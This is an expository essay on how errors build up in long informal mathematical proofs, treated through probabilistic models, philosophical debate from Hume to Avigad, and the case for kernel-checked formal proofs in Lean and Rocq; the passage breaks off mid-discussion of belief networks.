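# Error accumulation in long informal proofs and the case for mechanical checking

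## Informal proofs, formal proofs and the argument from length

A mathematical proof guarantees that its conclusion holds whenever its starting assumptions do, but only if every step follows. A single bad step among a thousand good ones leaves the conclusion unproved, and a longer proof has more chances to contain one. Mathematicians have long faced this problem, but it has become pressing because AI systems now produce proofs of hundreds of pages faster than anyone can read them. Some mathematicians conclude that a proof of this length should count as settled only if a computer program has checked every inference.

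### Two kinds of proof

Journals and textbooks print informal proofs, which mix ordinary prose with mathematical notation and leave many small steps to the reader. In a formal proof, every inference follows a fixed rule of a stated logical system, so a program can check it with no knowledge of the subject. The gap between the two is large. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) measures it for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a recent result about sets that barely grow when one adds their members together. The informal proof runs to about 13,000 words and has seventeen labelled statements, such as theorems and lemmas. The formal version has at least 910 separately stated definitions and results.

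Formal derivations are impractical to write by hand. Bourbaki, the group of mathematicians who began in the 1930s to rebuild their subject from axioms, took formal derivation as the measure of correctness but conceded almost immediately that they could not write derivations out in full. Computers made this practical through proof assistants, which are programs, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people write formal derivations and have them checked. Turning an informal statement or proof into one that a proof assistant can check is called formalization.

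Users of a proof assistant rarely spell out each inference. They type short commands, called tactics, which search for the inferences and assemble them. Tactics are complicated programs and may contain bugs, so Lean is designed so that nobody has to trust them. Every tactic must produce a complete proof object, and a small separate component, the kernel, does nothing but check that object. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass. Rocq divides the work in the same way. From here on, mechanical checking means acceptance of a formal derivation by a kernel, as opposed to reading by a person or a language model. Anyone who doubts the kernel can use independent checkers, which are separately written programs that recheck what a kernel has accepted. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites the arrival of large AI-generated proofs as one reason these checkers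 matter more than they used to.

### A missing hypothesis

Here is a claim with a short informal proof.

> **Claim.** If x and y are real numbers and x² = xy, then x = y.
>
> **Proof.** Write the hypothesis as x·x = x·y. Divide both sides by x. Then x = y.

Dividing both sides of x² = xy by x to conclude that x = y reads smoothly but is wrong. The division requires x ≠ 0, which the hypotheses do not include. If x = 0 and y = 5, both sides of the equation are 0, but x ≠ y.

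A human reader may or may not notice that x could be zero in a division by x, but a Lean user will get stuck soon after dividing. Division in Lean always returns a value, and when the denominator is zero that value is 0, so 1/0 = 0. Lean therefore accepts dividing both sides by x, and if x is 0, the new equation states that 0 = 0. The user gets stuck at the next step, simplifying x·y/x to y. The rule for this, `mul_div_cancel_left₀`, appears in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.GroupWithZero.Defs*, a page of documentation for Lean's mathematical library. It states that a·b/a = b and requires a proof that a ≠ 0. A companion rule, `mul_left_cancel₀`, goes straight from a·b = a·c to b = c without division, but requires the same proof. Either way, the user still has to prove x ≠ 0 and has nothing to prove it from. In a chat thread, Buzzard and Stanescu (2020) discussed how odd the 1/0 convention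 looks to mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, explained that the definitions are "liberal" and that the hypotheses are in the theorems instead.

So the formal system does not prevent anyone from writing down a nonsensical quotient. It prevents them from drawing a conclusion from it.

### Misprints, flaws and false theorems

When people say a proof "has a mistake", they may mean any of four things, some of which matter much more than others.

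A misprint is a place where the text differs from what the author meant. Had the proof above said "x·x = x·z", a reader would have put it right without breaking stride. Misprints do harm when somebody reasons from the printed version. J. E. Littlewood recalled that in a paper he wrote with Offord a plus sign dropped out and became, in effect, a multiplication sign, after which the two of them built the rest of the argument on the false formula. (The final result, he added in their defence, was known to be true.)

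A flaw is a step that does not follow as written, and it is repairable if someone can fix the argument. For example, suppose a proof that x = y whenever x ≥ y ≥ 0 and x² = xy divides both sides of the equation by x. This step is invalid if x = 0. But in that case y is also 0, because 0 ≤ y ≤ x, so the conclusion still holds. Adding a line to cover this case repairs the proof.

A flaw in a proof is fatal if no added lines can repair it. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but no repair can turn this into a valid method. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Its first published proof appeared in 1879, and about a decade passed before anyone pointed out the flaw. A proof that held up came only in 1976, and it relied on an exhaustive computer enumeration of cases. When someone finds a flaw, it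 is often unclear whether it is fatal, because that depends on what repairs people can think of.

A false theorem is a defect of the statement, whatever the argument for it looks like. The original claim about x² = xy is false, and so every proof of it must contain a fatal flaw. The reverse does not hold: a flawed proof may have a true conclusion, as the fraction and the map both show. DeDeo and Duede give an example that is easy to fall for. Suppose there is a largest prime number, N. Multiply together all the numbers up to N, add 1, and call the result M. No number from 2 to N divides M, therefore M is prime; but M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. There is indeed no largest prime. Yet the reason given for "M is prime" is not good enough. If N is 5 then M is 121, which no number from 2 to 5 divides and which equals 11 × 11. The usual proof takes a prime factor of M, which need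 not be M itself, and observes that it must exceed N. (One can also save the step where it stands, by recalling the assumption that no prime exceeds N, which leaves a composite M without any possible prime factor. The author of the flawed version does not do so.)

Statistics on how many proofs contain errors do not measure how many theorems are false, and most of the errors they count may be misprints.

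### What makes an informal proof correct

Philosophers of mathematics call the most widely held standard for judging the steps of a proof the Standard View. *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2019) defends this view, formulating it as the claim that an informal statement is a theorem if and only if its formal counterpart has a formal derivation. On this view, a referee who judges a proof correct is in effect judging that such a derivation exists and could be written in a system like Lean, even if the referee has never used one and wouldn't describe the judgment that way. The view fits the way mathematicians settle disputes. The doubter asks why a step follows, and the author replies with smaller steps, until they reach inferences that nobody contests.

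Taken literally, though, the standard accepts too many proofs. DeDeo and Duede distinguish two readings. On the thin reading, an informal proof meets the standard if there is any formal derivation of its theorem. The botched proof about primes would then pass, since every major proof assistant can derive that there is no largest prime. Passing therefore shows that the theorem is derivable but nothing about the particular proof. On the thick reading, the derivation must also represent the theorem adequately and follow the steps of the informal argument. It may fill gaps and perhaps reorder steps, but it must preserve which steps depend on which. No derivation can follow the inference from "no number up to N divides M" alone to "M is prime", because that inference is invalid.

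How an informal proof leads to such a derivation is disputed. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) describes the philosopher Yacin Hamami's view that a proof is rigorous if and only if someone can routinely translate it into a formal one. On this view, a trained reader breaks each inference into smaller ones until all of them match rules the reader already knows. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, a reply to Avigad, objects that Avigad wavers between treating informal proofs as abbreviated derivations and treating them as something richer that takes creativity to formalize.

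Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that good informal proofs can be formalized because logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, and that formalizability is not what makes those proofs good. This is a serious objection to the Standard View as a theory of why proofs are valuable, but it does little to undermine formal derivability as a test, because Weatherall and Wolfson grant that correct informal proofs can generally be formalized. *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) calls the claim that every proof has a derivation the Formalizability Thesis, and a claim of roughly that strength is enough for what follows. Here, an informal proof counts as correct when its theorem has a formal derivation that follows the proof's own steps.

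This standard makes length a problem because formal derivations are fragile. Even a simple result in number theory may take thousands of inferences from the axioms, and a single invalid inference means that there is no derivation. Avigad thinks the Standard View is essentially right, but he finds it puzzling how a fallible reader could ever be entitled to conclude that a faultless derivation exists.

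### The argument from length

The case for mechanical checking turns that puzzle into an argument with four premises.

1. Any step of an informal proof may be flawed. Write ε for the step error rate, the probability that a given step is flawed. As long as ε is above zero, the chance that the proof contains a flaw rises with the number of steps (how fast depends on how the errors are related), and novelty raises ε itself.
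2. Readers miss some flaws. Write d for the detection rate, the probability that one reviewer finds a given flaw. It is below 1 for people and for language models, and it falls as proofs become longer and less familiar.
3. Repeating the review does not remove what earlier reviews missed, because reviewers make correlated errors: they miss the same flaws more often than they would if they erred independently.
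4. The chance that mechanical checking fails does not grow with length and novelty in this way.

Conclusion: beyond some length, only mechanically checked proofs deserve full confidence.

The argument needs the first three premises together. If readers caught every flaw, it would not matter how frequent flaws were. Even careless readers would cover the whole proof between them if there were enough of them and each was careless about different things. Together, the three premises predict that undetected flaws, meaning those that remain after all the checking a proof has received, will accumulate. Premise 4 compares a kernel with a referee and does not require the kernel to be infallible. A kernel may have a bug, but it applies its rules to the millionth inference exactly as it did to the first, while a referee cannot guarantee the same consistency.

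The conclusion is vaguer than it looks in two places. First, "some length" is unspecified, and the argument's practical importance depends on the actual values. If ε is tiny and reviewers are good, the critical length might exceed that of any proof anyone will ever write, and the argument would be sound but irrelevant in practice. Second, it is unclear whether the confidence is in the theorem or in the proof. Suppose a mathematician has a 300-page informal proof written by an AI system and a Lean derivation of the same theorem obtained by another route. If the formal statement is the right one, the Lean derivation settles the theorem. But it doesn't show whether the 300 pages are sound, so it is of little help if the mathematician hoped to reuse their methods.

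Critics have disputed different premises. The objection from structure is directed at premise 1, which compares a proof to a chain that breaks at its weakest link. Real proofs consist of lemmas with clear boundaries, and the network of dependencies between claims may confine a flaw to one part of the proof, where the author can repair it. Modular structure also makes flaws easier to spot, so the objection bears on premise 2 as well. Critics who raise the objection from redundancy accept that flaws accumulate but deny that they undermine the conclusion, because a result supported by several lines of reasoning can still stand if one of them fails. This objection is also directed at premise 1, or more exactly at the unstated assumption that a flaw leaves the theorem without support.

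People who trust repeated review reject premise 3. If reviewers with different training, or language models from different developers, miss different flaws, then each further review leaves fewer flaws, and enough reviews might make an informal proof nearly as reliable as a mechanically checked one.

Some critics of Premise 4 worry about bugs in kernels. A more awkward worry is statement fidelity, that is, whether the formal statement and its definitions correctly express the informal theorem. No kernel can check that, and new mathematics tends to need new definitions, so this risk might grow with novelty after all.

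Weatherall and Wolfson hold that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. Their complaint is consistent with all four premises. If they are right, a library of mechanically checked theorems that nobody understands could deserve full confidence and still be of little value to mathematicians.

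## How the chance of an error grows with the number of steps

The first premise of the argument from length appears in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume observed that people make mistakes when they apply the rules of mathematics, even though the rules themselves are infallible. He wrote that a mathematician therefore regards a new proof as no more than probable. The mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over the proof, increases further when his friends approve, and is greatest when the whole scholarly world agrees.

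Hume's best example comes from bookkeeping. Merchants do not rely on the accountant's skill alone, because his reliability depends on his experience and on the length of the account. They get extra security from the way they structure the accounts. Hume then argues backwards from the long account to the single step. Any long addition breaks down into additions of two numbers. If each of these were certain, the total would be certain too. Nobody thinks the total of a long account is certain, so the small additions cannot be certain either. In the notation of premise 1, Hume infers that the step error rate ε is above zero because long sums are uncertain. (Strictly, this shows only that some of the small additions are uncertain. Hume covers the rest by assuming that if any single addition were certain, all of them would be.)

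### Doubts about doubts

Hume then built a far more radical argument on the same observation. Someone who judges that a proof is probably right ought to ask how reliable such judgements are. The answer is itself a fallible judgement, so it must be assessed in turn, and so on without end. Hume thought each round must reduce the original confidence, until none is left. Although he could find no error in this reasoning, he did not expect anyone to stop believing things as a result. He wrote that nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe, and that after the first round or two the doubts become too strained to have much influence.

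Thomas Reid gives the standard reply in *Of Reasoning* (1785). He imagines checking a proof in Euclid and finding it sound, then considering whether anything might have misled him and finding nothing. This second verdict is only probable, but it should strengthen the first, much as a favourable inquiry into a witness's character strengthens the testimony. Reid adds that even if every verdict were unfavourable, the doubts would shrink with each round, and an infinite series of shrinking quantities can have a finite sum.

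Millican reports in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that most recent commentators have defended Hume against this reply, at least in part. He sides with the critics, but on the more basic ground that reason never obliges anyone to begin the regress. Suppose you get quadratic equations right 95% of the time and will lose $1,000 if your next answer is wrong. You should be willing to pay up to $50 for insurance, so estimating your reliability is useful. To judge how reliable that estimate is, you would need records of how accurate your past estimates were. Hardly anyone has such records, and they probably wouldn't change your answer to the equation anyway.

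There is also a mistake in the arithmetic that many commentators have read into Hume. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, imagine a mathematician, Maurice, who adds the first thousand whole numbers by hand and gets 500,500. Let A be the claim that this total is right, and B the claim that Maurice is at least 75% likely to have got it right. The usual reconstruction of the regress multiplies the probability of A given B by the probability of B, then multiplies by another factor for each further doubt, and the product dwindles to nothing. But the rule of total probability has two terms:

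P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B)

The second term covers the possibility that Maurice is less reliable than he believes but has the right total anyway, perhaps because two of his mistakes cancelled out. Atkinson and Peijnenburg set the two conditional probabilities at 0.9 and 0.5 for illustration, and use the same values at every level of doubt. Maurice's confidence then falls from 0.9 to 0.86 to 0.844 and converges to 5/6. With some other values, it rises with each added level of doubt.

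Probabilities should be multiplied when every item has to succeed. Millican's example is an accumulator bet, which pays out only if all of several predictions come true, so each added prediction lowers the chance of winning. The steps of a proof are like those predictions, but doubts about doubts are not. Hume's remark about long accounts therefore still holds even if his regress argument fails.

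### The chain model

The chain model makes that remark precise. Suppose that a proof has n steps, that all of them must be correct, and that each is flawed with probability ε, independently of the others. Each step is then correct with probability 1 − ε, and the whole proof is sound with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nε).

The approximation holds because the logarithm of 1 − ε is very close to −ε when ε is small. The product nε is the average number of flaws in a proof of n steps. If that average is one, the chance that a proof has no flaws is 1/e, or about 37%, because some proofs contain two or three flaws and offset those with none.

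Avigad uses this arithmetic to quantify his puzzle about how fallible readers could meet the Standard View. If a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging every step correctly is about 37% for a derivation of 100 steps, less than 14% for 200 and less than 2% for 400. The 1% is illustrative and describes the reader's errors rather than the author's, but the formula is the same. Informal proofs make the difficulty worse because they give the reader less information for judging each step.

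Long proofs also rest on earlier theorems, and a flaw in one of those can undermine the new result. If a paper relies on twenty published results, each with an independent 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all twenty are sound is about 67%. This figure doesn't include the chance of an error in the paper's own argument.

With a lower error rate, a proof can run longer before it is likely to contain an error. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, point out that at an error rate of 0.1% a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely to have failed than not. The crossover is at 693 steps, and for an error rate ε it lies near 0.69/ε. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows proofs ten times as long at the same risk. Being 99% sure of a proof with 10,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in a million.

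Mathematicians can obviously judge at least some proofs reliably, so Avigad infers that the simple picture leaves something out, not that most of mathematics is wrong. He looks for the missing part in how mathematicians structure their arguments. Another possibility is that 1% is far too high. If 95% of 400-step proofs were sound, for example, ε would be about 0.013% under the chain model, or one flawed step in 7,800.

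### Routine steps and new ones

Some steps are much riskier than others. Hume noted that the probability of error depends on "the simplicity or intricacy of the question". If step i has its own error rate εᵢ, the chance that the proof is sound is the product of the factors 1 − εᵢ. When the rates are small, this is roughly exp(−Σεᵢ), where Σεᵢ is the sum of the rates. The risk then depends almost entirely on this sum, and the number of steps matters only because each step adds to it.

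A proof with 1,000 steps might have 950 routine manipulations with an error rate of 0.001% each and 50 new arguments with an error rate of 1% each. (These rates and those in the examples below are invented.) The error rates add up to 0.0095 for the routine steps and 0.5 for the new ones, so the chance of at least one error is about 40%. Removing every routine step would barely reduce it. Doubling the number of routine steps would raise it to 41%, while doubling the number of new steps would raise it to 64%.

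A page count can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of error. A 300-page proof that consists mostly of standard calculations may be safer than a 20-page proof that introduces a new method. The example also shows that referees should focus on the new steps. If the author rechecks those steps and halves their error rate, the chance of a flaw falls from 40% to 23%. The same effort on the routine steps would make almost no difference.

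This advice assumes that the author and the referee can tell which steps are routine. A step that begins with "clearly" may hide a missing hypothesis, and hurried readers skip such steps. If ten of the 950 supposedly routine steps are as risky as the new ones, the chance of a flaw rises from 40% to 46%.

### What counts as a step

The chain model also has no natural way to count steps. A proof with 100 steps and an error rate of 1% per step has a 36.6% chance of being sound. If we split each step into ten smaller ones with a tenth of the risk, the same proof has 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, and its chance of being sound is 36.8%. The two figures differ only because we rounded the risk of each smaller step to exactly a tenth. An error rate per step is therefore meaningless unless one also says how large a step is.

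Viteri and DeDeo's data show how much the number of steps in a proof depends on what counts as a step. They mapped which claims rest on which in various proofs. Euclid's geometry comes to 475 claims when they follow the references in the Greek text, and to 174,597 when they extract the network from a version in the proof assistant Coq. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the Coq network breaks the reasoning into tiny fragments that no human author would write down. If someone carelessly applied an error rate of 0.1% per claim to both, Euclid's geometry would have a 62% chance of being sound on the first count and practically no chance on the second.

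Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is one of the most demanding arguments in modern mathematics, but it has only 142 claims in the same data, less than a third of Euclid's total. The count is low because Viteri and DeDeo coded only the dependencies that Wiles mentions explicitly. With a 0.1% chance of error per claim, his proof would look much safer than Euclid's.

It is better to estimate the number of flaws in the whole proof, or in a given amount of text, than the chance of an error in each step. If proofs of a certain kind contain one flaw per 50 pages on average, then a 300-page proof contains six on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.25%. Pages are also an imperfect unit, since some authors write more densely than others, but two people counting the pages of a manuscript will get the same number.

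Dividing a proof into smaller steps without adding detail doesn't change the risk of error, because the argument stays the same. Adding detail may change the risk. For example, writing out why the division in the earlier proof about x² = xy was allowed would have exposed the missing hypothesis. The extra text can also introduce slips, but these are often easier to repair. A thirty-page version of a ten-page proof may therefore be safer than the original. Premise 1 is right about proofs that are long because they contain more mathematics, but it doesn't follow that explaining a proof more fully makes it less reliable.

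### Errors that come together

Reid held that the conclusion of a chain of reasoning can have no more evidence than its weakest link. For a chain of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, his maxim limits confidence to at most 99%, while the chain model gives 37%. These figures are compatible because the maxim sets only an upper limit. How close a proof comes to that limit depends on whether its errors are independent.

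Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of being flawed. If every step applies the same definition, and the only possible error is that the author has misunderstood it, then either all the steps are flawed or none are, and the proof has a 99% chance of being sound. If instead two flaws never occur in the same proof, each step is the flawed one in a separate 1% of cases. Together these make up all the cases, so the proof is certain to contain a flaw. In general, the chance of at least one flaw is no lower than the largest individual error rate and no higher than the sum of all the rates.

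Real errors probably tend to cluster, if only because some authors are more careful than others. To see the effect, suppose that ε is constant within each proof but varies between proofs according to a Beta(1,99) distribution, whose density is 99(1 − ε)⁹⁸. The average error rate is still 1%, but about 63% of proofs have a lower rate and a few have a much higher one. To find the chance that a randomly chosen proof of n steps is sound, average (1 − ε)ⁿ over this distribution:

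∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ⁿ × 99(1 − ε)⁹⁸ dε = 99/(99 + n)

This falls much more slowly than the exponential formula.

| Number of steps | Chance of soundness if every proof has ε = 1% | Chance of soundness if ε varies around an average of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 200 | 13% | 33% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% |

The difference comes from the careful authors. Long proofs by careless authors almost always fail, so nearly all the sound ones come from people with very low error rates. Among the sound 400-step proofs in this population, the author's average error rate is 0.2% per step rather than 1%.

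The middle column still applies to proofs by an author whose own error rate is 1%. The last column is for a reader who doesn't know how careful the author was, and who can learn a lot about that from the first few pages. In this population, a reader who finds a flaw in the first step should roughly double the estimated chance of an error in the next one, from 1% to 2%. Referees are therefore right to become suspicious of a whole manuscript after finding one bad lemma.

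The slow decline also depends on some authors having error rates close to zero. If every author had an error rate of at least 0.5% per step, no more than 0.7% of 1,000-step proofs would be sound, however the rates varied. The share of very long proofs that are sound therefore depends far more on the most careful authors than on average ones.

### From a flawed proof to a false theorem

All the figures so far concern the proof, but a theorem with a flawed proof may still be true, just as Maurice's total may be right despite his mistakes. The same rule of total probability applies. A sound proof guarantees its theorem, so

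P(true) = P(sound) + P(true given flawed) × P(flawed).

The chain model supplies P(sound) and P(flawed), but it has nothing to offer on how often a theorem with a flawed proof is true.

The only evidence is anecdotal, and *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many of the anecdotes. Ralph Boas edited *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that reviews new papers. According to the mathematician Richard Hamming, Boas said that most of the new results were true but that their proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". When German editors prepared the collected papers of David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his age, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. Over three years, she repaired everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis.

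The essay describes this evidence as anecdotal, and Hilbert's papers are not typical. Such flaws might be more common than people realize. A counterexample can expose a false theorem, but a true theorem has no counterexamples, so a flaw in its proof can go unnoticed for longer.

Boas's remark gives a rough idea of the numbers. Suppose that half of all proofs are flawed and that "most" means that 95% of the results are true. Then 90% of the theorems with flawed proofs must be true, since 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Now apply the same 90% to Avigad's 400-step example. The proof has less than a 2% chance of being sound, but the theorem has about a 90% chance of being true. Almost all of that confidence comes from the second term of the formula, and hardly any of it from the possibility that the proof works. (This is generous, since what holds for ordinary papers may not hold for proofs as unreliable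 as these.)

The figure is probably high because mathematicians seldom choose what to prove at random. Before attempting a proof, they have often checked special cases, noticed analogies with known theorems, or seen that the statement fits a larger pattern. By Bayes' rule, the appearance of a convincing argument multiplies the odds based on this prior evidence by g/b, where g is the probability that a true statement of the relevant kind receives a convincing argument, sound or flawed, and b is the same probability for a false statement.

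Suppose this ratio is 10. If experts already considered a statement 90% likely to be true, its prior odds are 9 to 1, and the argument raises them to 90 to 1, or about 99%. If they had considered it only 10% likely, the same argument would raise the probability to about 53%. Two equally persuasive manuscripts can therefore deserve very different degrees of confidence. Length affects b because a longer argument has more places where a fatal flaw can go unnoticed, which makes it easier for a false statement to acquire a convincing proof. As b approaches g, the argument raises the probability less and less above the prior.

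Prior evidence about a theorem also affects how likely its proof is to be sound. A sound proof can only have a true conclusion, so the probability that the proof is sound can't exceed the probability that the theorem is true. If a short and apparently flawless argument contradicts a well-established result, a sensible reader will conclude that it contains a flaw even before finding one. The chain model does not account for this when ε is a fixed property of the author.

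Viteri and DeDeo think that this kind of backward reasoning is a normal part of how mathematicians come to believe proofs. The steps support the conclusion, and a plausible conclusion in turn makes the steps more credible. They also warn that this can mislead, because an argument with a logical error may have many reasonable consequences, which can make mathematicians confident in the argument itself. Their example is Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. Gaps in its proofs lasted a long time because some steps were so intuitive that people neglected flaws in the more basic claims those steps relied on.

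## Whether modular structure and multiple lines of argument stop errors from accumulating

The most serious objection to premise 1 is that real proofs tolerate errors better than the chain model implies. Avigad answers his own puzzle about long proofs by arguing that mathematicians write them to survive mistakes, much as engineers give a bridge more supports than it needs. Readers can credit a paper with a theorem even if one of its lemmas is misstated, provided the correction is minor. If proofs are generally like this, a long one may contain many flaws and still establish its conclusion.

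### How mathematicians make proofs robust

Avigad describes three general strategies: keep the critical information to a minimum, make errors as easy to detect as possible, and use redundancy.

Readers have less to check when most of an argument is familiar. For example, every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, apart from the order. Nearly the same is true of the Gaussian integers, which are the complex numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. Both proofs rely on division with remainder, and they differ mainly in how one measures the size of the remainder. A reader who knows the first proof can concentrate on the few places where the two systems differ.

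Avigad illustrates why errors should be conspicuous with a story about the mathematician Jon Borwein, who once showed an audience a sum that a computer algebra system had got wrong. The system gave a negative answer even though none of the terms was negative. Borwein counted such an obvious error in the software's favour, because people tend to accept a wrong answer that looks right.

Mathematicians get a similar benefit from stating lemmas more generally than they need to, since a general claim is easier to refute. For example, the rule (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ holds for ordinary multiplication. If an author claims it for all groups, a class of algebraic systems that includes the ways of shuffling cards, a trained reader will try it on three cards. Let a swap the first two cards and b the last two. Doing either swap twice restores the original order, so a²b² changes nothing. But doing a, b, a, b in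 order moves every card, so (ab)² is not equal to a²b² and the rule fails.

Redundancy means having more than one way to reach a result. If three routes to a conclusion each have an independent 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Mathematicians have published more than two hundred proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a central theorem of number theory, and papers often mention in passing that a result also follows in some other way. Avigad admits that redundancy conflicts with keeping information to a minimum, because a second route gives the reader more to take in, but he thinks it is often worthwhile.

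Only redundancy lets a conclusion survive an undetected flaw. Errors are less common in familiar arguments and easier to detect when they are conspicuous, but the chain model still applies in both cases.

### Lemmas and repairs

Dividing a proof into lemmas helps with all three strategies, according to Avigad. The rest of the proof uses only a lemma's statement, not its proof. The statement works like an interface between two parts of a computer program, which lets a programmer rewrite one part without changing the other.

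Suppose the faulty claim from earlier, that x² = xy implies x = y, appears as a lemma in a long paper. The author can repair it by adding the hypothesis x ≠ 0, but then has to check that x is not zero wherever the paper uses the lemma. If the paper uses it three times, and x is always the length of a side of a triangle, this takes a few minutes. If x can be zero in one of those places, that part of the paper needs a new argument, which may not exist.

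Dividing a long proof into lemmas helps more when an error is in a lemma's proof than when it is in the lemma's statement. If a lemma is true but its proof is faulty, someone can replace the proof and leave everything else alone, but if the lemma is false, every result that uses it must be rechecked.

According to DeDeo's *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023), the mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes between local and global errors in a proof. Tao holds that local errors have mathematical properties that make them easier to fix. A lost factor of 2 in one estimate is a natural example of a local error, if the rest of the proof needs only some finite bound. By contrast, an argument that would also prove a known falsehood has a problem that goes beyond any single line, and a reader may be sure that it fails without knowing where.

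Some mathematicians plan to make local repairs. A reviewer of DeDeo's essay described assuming that an object with convenient properties exists, while suspecting that its definition is slightly wrong. The reviewer would then work out the hard part of the argument, see what the object had to do, and go back to correct the definition.

In *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020), Hamami argues that if a proof contains only repairable mistakes, mathematicians with enough time and energy should be able to correct it in a finite number of rounds of checking and repair. He thinks this separates proof from other reliable ways of forming beliefs. But the argument does not cover fatal flaws, and each round helps only if somebody finds the mistakes, which is the subject of premise 2.

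Modular structure does not by itself reduce the chance that a proof contains a flaw. Suppose a 100-step proof with a 1% error rate per step is divided into ten lemmas of ten steps. Each lemma is sound with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. All ten are sound with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, the same as for the undivided proof. However, modular structure makes more of the flaws repairable.

Some invented figures show how much this helps. Suppose a 300-page manuscript has six flaws on average, and its structure makes 95% of flaws repairable. It then has 0.3 fatal flaws on average and a 74% chance of having none. If only 70% of flaws were repairable, that chance would be 17%. Fatal flaws still accumulate with length, however. A 3,000-page manuscript with the better structure would have three on average and only a 5% chance of having none.

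### Larvor's reply

The philosopher Brendan Larvor, in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, praises Avigad's list of strategies but denies that it supports the Standard View. The strategies help make an informal argument sound on its own terms, and they hardly involve formal derivations. Showing that sound informal arguments can be formalized requires separate results in logic. Someone who rejects the Standard View could therefore adopt the whole list.

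This does not weaken the objection to premise 1, which requires only that the strategies work. Larvor's remark that most of the strategies would also be good advice for lawyers and historians is a more serious problem for the objection. Both professions reuse arguments that have stood up to testing and look for several grounds for the same conclusion, but nobody expects their conclusions to be as certain as theorems. The strategies therefore cannot fully explain why mathematics is so reliable. Part of the explanation may be that individual mathematical inferences have a very low error rate.

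Larvor also attributes much of a proof's robustness to its readers, who can correct slips because they understand what the argument is about. One of his examples is the claim that on any two potatoes one can find closed loops of the same size and shape. The proof is to imagine pushing one potato into the other and take the loop where the two skins meet. A reader who pictures this could easily correct a clumsy or misprinted version of the proof, but one who can only follow the text line by line could not. The same proof can therefore be robust for an expert and fragile for a novice.

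### What a second route is worth

Viteri and DeDeo give a formula for the benefit of redundancy by comparing two ways to arrange 2k steps. If the steps form a single chain, the conclusion loses its support when any of them fails, which has probability

1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ.

If they form two independent routes of k steps each, the conclusion loses its support only when both routes fail:

(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)².

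With ε = 1% and k = 10, the first figure is 18% and the second is 0.9%. The chance of a flaw somewhere among the twenty steps is 18% either way, so redundancy doesn't stop flaws from accumulating, but it makes them less likely to matter.

This works less well when the routes are long. If each route has 100 steps, each fails 63% of the time, and both fail 40% of the time. Providing alternatives at every stage of the argument works much better. Viteri and DeDeo cite John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that multiple paths in a modular design can overcome the noise from faulty logic gates. The table applies this idea to proofs, with ε = 1% and stages of ten steps.

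| Arrangement | Steps to write | Chance that the conclusion loses its support |
|---|---|---|
| One route of 100 steps | 100 | 63% |
| Two separate routes of 100 steps | 200 | 40% |
| 10 stages, each with two routes | 200 | 8.8% |
| 100 stages, each with two routes | 2,000 | 60% |
| 100 stages, each with three routes | 3,000 | 8.4% |

Here an argument with ten times as many stages needs only about one more route per stage to keep the risk roughly constant. The objection is strongest in this case, because length would hardly matter if authors supplied independent routes at every stage and added a few more as their proofs grew.

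In practice, authors seldom prove every lemma twice, and when they do, the two proofs often have something in common. Return to Avigad's three routes, each with a 25% chance of failing. Suppose that all three use the same lemma, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that they are otherwise independent. For the total risk on each route to stay at 25%, the rest of the route must fail one time in six. The chance that all three fail is then

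0.1 + 0.9 × (1/6)³ ≈ 10.4%,

compared with 1.6% if they had nothing in common. Adding more routes through the same lemma could never bring the risk below 10%.

Even a fully independent second route protects only the theorem. It does not repair the flawed proof.

### Belief in a network of claims

Viteri and DeDeo are mainly interested in how mathematicians come to believe long proofs. They treat their maps of proofs as dependency networks and simulate a reader who accepts or rejects each claim and keeps revising these verdicts. When revising a verdict, the reader looks only at the claims that the claim directly depends on and those that directly depend on it.

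A mathematical claim gains support from the premises it is deduced from and also from its plausible consequences, which Viteri and DeDeo call abduction. Their example is the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Everyone already believed that 1 + 1 = 2, so deriving it makes the axioms more credible.

A neighbour's influence on a claim depends on the error rate, ε. In the simplest version of the model, each accepted neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by (1 − ε)/ε, and each rejected neighbour divides them by the same factor. When ε is 1%, the factor is 99, so a claim with two accepted neighbours and one rejected neighbour has odds of 99 × 99 ÷ 99, or 99 to 1. This leaves out the reader's initial attitude, which Viteri and DeDeo set to a mild bias towards acceptance. The degree of belief in a claim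 is the share of the time the simulated reader accepts it.

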